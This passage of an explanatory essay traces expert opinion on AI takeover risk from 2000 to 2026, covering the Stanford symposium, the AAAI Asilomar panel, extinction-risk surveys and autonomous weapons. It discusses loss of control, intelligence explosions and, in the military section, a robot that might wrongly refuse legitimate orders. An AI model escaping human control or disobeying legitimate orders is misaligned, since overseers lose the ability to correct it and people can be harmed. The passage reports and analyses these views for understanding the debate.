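Colton cited no poll, and he added the words "in our opinion". The committee's members presumably knew many researchers, so their impression is some evidence. But Colton did not explain what the majority believed. Researchers could have disagreed with Warwick because they thought machines could never take over, or because they thought machines would need another 500 years to do so.

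The committee also refused to make long-term predictions of its own, preferring to work on programs that proved theorems or found the structures of proteins. This was prudent, but it limited what the society could tell the public. The committee could fairly say that Warwick had no good grounds for his forecast, but calling the forecast false would have been a long-term prediction too.

### Eight speakers at Stanford

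Colton wanted a reasoned debate about the future of technology instead of "tantalising stories". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had tried to hold one at Stanford University eight months earlier, titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" It took place on April Fool's Day, but Kevin Kelly, a Wired editor on the panel, insisted in an essay of the same title on his blog, The Technium, that the question was serious. According to a report on the website The Integrity Papers, 700 to 800 people attended.

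Engelbart (2000) forwarded the event announcement to a mailing list under the title *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. The main speakers were Bill Joy, Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms. The panellists were Kelly, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, the radio astronomer Frank Drake, and John Koza, who had extended Holland's method to evolve whole computer programs.

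They disagreed about how soon machines would match people. Kurzweil and Moravec expected growing computer power to make this happen within decades. In the transcript of his talk, Moravec predicts household robots with roughly the abilities of a lizard by about 2010 and of a mouse some ten years later. He expects robots that can reason within thirty or forty years of the talk.

Holland replied that software had not kept pace with chips. According to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, he gave the example of Go, where adding rows and columns to the board multiplies the number of possible positions so quickly that it outpaces any gain in computer speed. He also thought that forecasts 30 years ahead had always failed unless they rested on a strong theory, and that nobody had one for intelligence.

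Koza was cautious for a different reason. He estimated that evolving a program to do what a brain does in one second took about 10¹⁵ operations. Linksvayer (2000), reporting from the audience in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, was not persuaded, because people need to evolve a program only once and can then copy it as often as they like.

The speakers also argued over whether to give up dangerous research, as Joy wanted. Linksvayer recalled Joy putting the chance of human extinction at 30% to 50%. Moravec answered that people would mobilise against an engineered disease much as an immune system responds to an infection. He said the possibility of stopping the new technologies was "essentially zero", because a company that improved even one process slightly would grow at its rivals' expense.

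Merkle wanted researchers to find out whether nanotechnology would favour attackers or defenders. A Slashdot reader who was there recalled that Joy asked for a show of hands on the question, and about half the hall chose attackers and a third chose defenders. Merkle then asked who thought the matter needed more study, and over two-thirds raised their hands, which means many people who had chosen a side must also have wanted more study.

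In these accounts, nobody argued that robots would organise a revolt. Joy mainly feared that day malicious people with engineered diseases or self-copying machines. The panel was not a fair sample of researchers. Hofstadter admitted that he had invited nobody who thought machine intelligence impossible, and one Slashdot reader complained that he should have asked the people who were trying to build it.

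### The Asilomar panel

The closest thing to an official view came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Tom Mitchell, who had proposed sanity checks for robots in 2004, and Sebastian Thrun, who led the team that built the driverless car Stanley.

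Nineteen of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Horvitz and Selman chose it partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. But the two stressed that the biologists had faced a sudden advance and halted some experiments, whereas AI researchers found their progress rather disappointing.

In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" among the panel about a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panel was equally sceptical of the singularity and of the "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement, that would cause it. Horvitz and Selman did not say how many panellists held each view.

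The panel still recommended research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, so that these systems would surprise people less often. Some members also wanted technical work on the different forms an intelligence explosion could take and how likely and dangerous each would be. Other proposals dealt with nearer-term problems, such as privacy, legal liability and malware that could learn about its victims.

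The same group suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Horvitz and Selman did not give that explanation in their report. The panel could reasonably be confident and still want more research, but it proposed to announce its confidence before anyone had done the work that some members thought would show how likely the danger was.

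At least one member was much less sceptical than the report. David McAllester, who directed a computer science institute in Chicago, described his views to his colleague Lance Fortnow (2009), who published them on his blog as *The Singularity*. McAllester expected an intelligence explosion, which he called the "AI chain reaction". He thought machines could surpass human thinking within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. Fortnow disagreed because he believed people think in ways computers never can.

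Mitchell told The New York Times (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009) that he had arrived at Asilomar very optimistic and thinking Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. He left wanting to be more outspoken, particularly about how much personal data companies collected.

Outside the panel, Kuipers had left the question open in 2006. He wrote that people in 2050 might laugh at the worry, as people now laugh at the physicists who wondered whether the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, "but perhaps not."

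The panel is the best evidence from the decade that leading researchers thought a loss of control unlikely. But it had only 25 members, whom the society's leaders had selected, and it does not show that researchers in general thought the question silly.

### What the polls asked

The early polls asked mostly about dates. In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, to mark fifty years since the meeting that launched the field. A poll there asked when computers would be able to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence". According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, 41% of respondents said "More than 50 years" and another 41% said "Never". Nobody knows how many people replied, and many of them were probably students.

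The wording resembles the proposal for the original meeting, quoted in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Moor, 2006). The organisers conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. If their answers are taken literally, two-fifths of the respondents at the anniversary rejected the field's founding conjecture. Some of them may have thought that "every aspect" included consciousness, in which case they could answer "Never" and still expect very capable machines.

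Three years later Ben Goertzel, who had profiled de Garis, and two colleagues surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives their median dates for a machine passing the Turing test, which requires it to converse so well that a judge takes it for a person: 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. These dates are far earlier than most of the Dartmouth answers, most likely because people who doubt machine intelligence seldom attend a conference about building it.

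According to Slashdot's *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, four respondents to the AGI-09 survey put the chance that such a machine would be bad for humanity above 60%, whether a private company, an army or an open-source project built it. But "bad for humanity" need not mean rebellion. One respondent expected AI to eliminate almost all decently paid jobs, which would be bad for many people even if the machines followed orders.

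Surveys in the 2010s asked about extreme outcomes more directly. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked how likely it was that machines able to do most human jobs would be "extremely bad" for humanity, meaning an existential catastrophe. Participants at conferences on general AI gave an average of 24%, while the field's most-cited authors gave 8%.

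AI Impacts, a research project that studies forecasts about AI, later surveyed much larger numbers of researchers who had published at leading conferences. It gave human extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome.

| Survey | Replies | Chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, conferences on general AI | 72 | 24% (mean) |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors | 29 | 8% (mean) |
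| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 5% (median) |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 5% (median) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 5% (median) |

The median researcher gave extinction or something comparable a 5% chance, which makes it unlikely but is too high to count as a dismissal. In the 2016 survey, about 70% of respondents said Stuart Russell's argument about machines with badly chosen goals pointed to at least a moderately important problem.

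Small changes in the wording of survey questions made a large difference to the answers. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. It asked others for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and the median answer was 10%. The second question covered only some of the ways the outcome could happen, so its answer should not have been higher, and respondents had probably not worked out careful probabilities. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

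Even in 2016, people could mistake a survey about when superintelligence would arrive for one about whether it was dangerous. Oren Etzioni, who had served on the AAAI panel, asked fellows of the association when they expected superintelligence, meaning a machine much more intelligent than the best human minds in practically every field. *Timeline of AI timelines* records that 80 replied. Two-thirds said it would take more than 25 years, and a quarter said it would never come. Etzioni published the result under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity, but he had not asked them whether it was. The two-thirds could have included fellows who expected superintelligence in 30 years and feared it.

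None of these surveys asked about an organised uprising by robots. The question about losing control comes closest, but it covers a peaceful takeover as well as a violent one.

### Armed robots under human command

Researchers who doubted that machines would rebel often worried about what people would do with them. According to The New York Times, the scientists at Asilomar agreed that robots that could kill autonomously already existed or soon would.

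The US Navy had already paid for a study of the subject. The philosophers Patrick Lin and Keith Abney and the roboticist George Bekey wrote it under the title "Autonomous Military Robotics: Risk, Design, and Ethics", and Cal Poly, a Californian university, lists it under December 2008. In *Robots in War*, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) explained why they thought the risks were pressing. Congress wanted a third of America's deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015, and the three writers feared that these deadlines would encourage poor design. Yet a Pentagon plan for unmanned systems up to 2032 did not use the word "ethics".

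In October 2007 a partly autonomous South African cannon malfunctioned and killed nine soldiers on its own side. In April 2008 the US Army grounded several robots with machine guns in Iraq. According to early reports, the robots had aimed at friendly soldiers without an order, but later reports contradicted this.

Lin and colleagues rejected the belief that robots do only what people program them to do. Teams write programs with millions of lines, and no one on the team knows the whole program. Designers also cannot be sure what a learning robot will learn, because if they could predict it, they would program it in. Warwick had drawn a similar lesson from his robots at Reading, but Lin and colleagues used it only to predict accidents.

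They also feared that weapons could react to one another too quickly for people to intervene. Something similar happened to the power grid in 2003, when a fallen tree set off a chain of automatic shutdowns that cut power to tens of millions of people in the United States and Canada, with almost no time for anyone to stop it.

One danger on their list, that a robot might refuse a legitimate order, does resemble rebellion. The laws of war require soldiers to refuse clearly unlawful orders, so engineers who want a law-abiding robot have to let it disobey sometimes. If it misjudges the situation, it will disobey when it should not. This would result from its makers' attempt to make it ethical rather than from any aims of its own.

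Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thought armed robots could make war less cruel. He did not expect them to be perfect, but he told Live Science's *Robot Madness* that he was convinced they could behave more ethically than human soldiers. Soldiers commit crimes out of anger, fear and exhaustion, which robots do not feel. Human soldiers also did not set an especially high standard. Lin and colleagues cite an army survey in which about 10% of American soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians unnecessarily, and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour.

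Noel Sharkey replied that a robot without anger also has no compassion. His examples were civilians who wander into the line of fire and children an army has forced to fight. A human soldier who sees a frightened child with a rifle may hold fire even when the law would allow a shot.

Arkin was describing what robots might one day do and Sharkey what they could not yet do, so both could have been right. But Arkin's argument depends on robots learning to tell soldiers from civilians, which Sharkey had said they could not reliably do. A fault in a program is also present in every robot that runs it, whereas one soldier's cruelty usually affects the people near him.

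Live Science reported that experts considered an armed uprising by machines a distant prospect. Lin, however, expected that within the century, and perhaps within 10 or 20 years, robots would decide for themselves whom to attack. Some machines, including the US Navy's anti-missile guns, could already fire without a human decision.

### Reasons other than the arguments

Anders Sandberg, who studied future risks at the University of Oxford, suspected that robots' failures had made their builders overconfident about safety. "Most robots, after all, have a hard time not falling over", he said in a discussion quoted in Alphr's *Reality check*. Someone who spends all day trying to get a robot across a room will find it hard to imagine it rebelling. Sandberg saw a similar mistake in synthetic biology, where people expected to change the world with new organisms but judged their safety by existing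 ones, which could not change it.

Robots' daily failures are also evidence of what they can and can't do, though, and people who repair robots know far more about this than people who watch films about them. In *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, Markoff (2015) contrasted the dexterous killer robots of recent films with the machines in a DARPA contest for rescue robots. At the finals the next month, several robots fell over while trying to open a door or climb out of a car. Sandberg's criticism applies only when researchers judge the machines they hope to build by the weakness of present robots.

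In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the Asilomar meeting, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. He then described a change of mood among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear.

The researchers' change of mind as machine vision improved suggests that many had dismissed the danger at least partly because they thought machines were incapable. Better vision would have given them little reason to reconsider if they had relied only on machines having no motive to rebel, or on people correcting each new model. But the evidence for this change is one chairman's impression, and no survey followed the same people over those years.

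Fear for their reputations may have kept some researchers quiet. Sandberg said that the weirder a risk is, the more embarrassing it is to study. When a Business Insider journalist asked for interviews in the 2010s for *Scientists Are Afraid To Talk About The Robot Apocalypse*, four well-known figures declined. A fifth said privately that people in robotics thought the subject could damage their credibility, and that others had already explained it well enough. Those who stayed quiet could have been either worried about the subject or bored by it. Either way, the public heard mainly from people willing to be quoted, who tended to have strong opinions.

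Researchers also had an interest in keeping the public calm. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether premature anxiety might slow or shut down valuable research. He thought people were already dying in healthcare and transport because of delays in using AI. He still proposed studying how people might lose control of AI and how to prevent it. Lin and colleagues drew a similar lesson from genetically modified food, where they thought neglecting public concerns had caused a backlash.

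Leading AI developers were often impatient with the question in the mid-2010s. Andrew Ng, another member of the AAAI panel, compared trying to stop AI turning evil to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, complained of hype from clever people who did not work in AI. "Of course we can stop it", he said, because "we're designing these things". Alphr's writer found it hard to separate expertise from vested interest in such remarks. Hassabis's interest is a reason to check his claim, but it does not make it false. A better objection is that designing a machine does not guarantee control over it, as Lin and colleagues had pointed out.

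The press preferred extreme views. Colton remarked that stories about machine masters had always sold well. The New York Times, for example, headlined its report on Asilomar with scientists' worry that machines might outsmart people, although most of the panel doubted this. Fortnow thought the article "read a bit like a bad science fiction story". A journalist at Business Insider admitted that readers do not care about the technical problems of robot navigation but are enthralled by a robot with a gun and a mission.

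This led some people to suspect the alarmists' motives. Linksvayer accepted many of Joy's concerns but thought Joy's approach "seems contrived to create fame for himself". Colton called Warwick a masterful self-publicist. Warwick did seek attention, and it helped him sell books. The charge is less convincing against Joy, who was already well known and called for restrictions on technology while working for a large technology company.

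In the University of Cambridge's *We ask the experts*, the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson argued that people's fear of robots reflects their fear of one another more than anything about the machines. She pointed out that no robot had ever risen up. Daniel Wolpert, an engineer who answered the same questions, thought it reasonable to be concerned about a time when robots were more intelligent than people and could design better robots. Richardson may be right about why stories of robot uprisings are popular. But the question would already be settled if machines had risen up before, so the lack of a precedent is weak evidence about machines that nobody has built yet.

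### Who spoke for the field by 2026

Hassabis changed his public position. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the statement, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, though Ng did not.

In February 2026 more than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published the second International AI Safety Report. Their group was much larger than the Asilomar panel and had the support of about 30 governments, but it addressed largely the same questions. They judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were acquiring some of them. They also reported that experts disagreed about how likely a serious loss of control was, whereas Horvitz and Selman had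 reported overall scepticism 17 years earlier.

Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for AI companies to coordinate on the pace of progress. He trained as a physicist and worked as an AI researcher before he ran a company, so nobody can dismiss him as an outsider to the field, as people did Joy and Warwick. He has a commercial interest in people believing his products are powerful, but the limits he asked for would also bind his own company, and he did not predict that its machines would organise a revolt.
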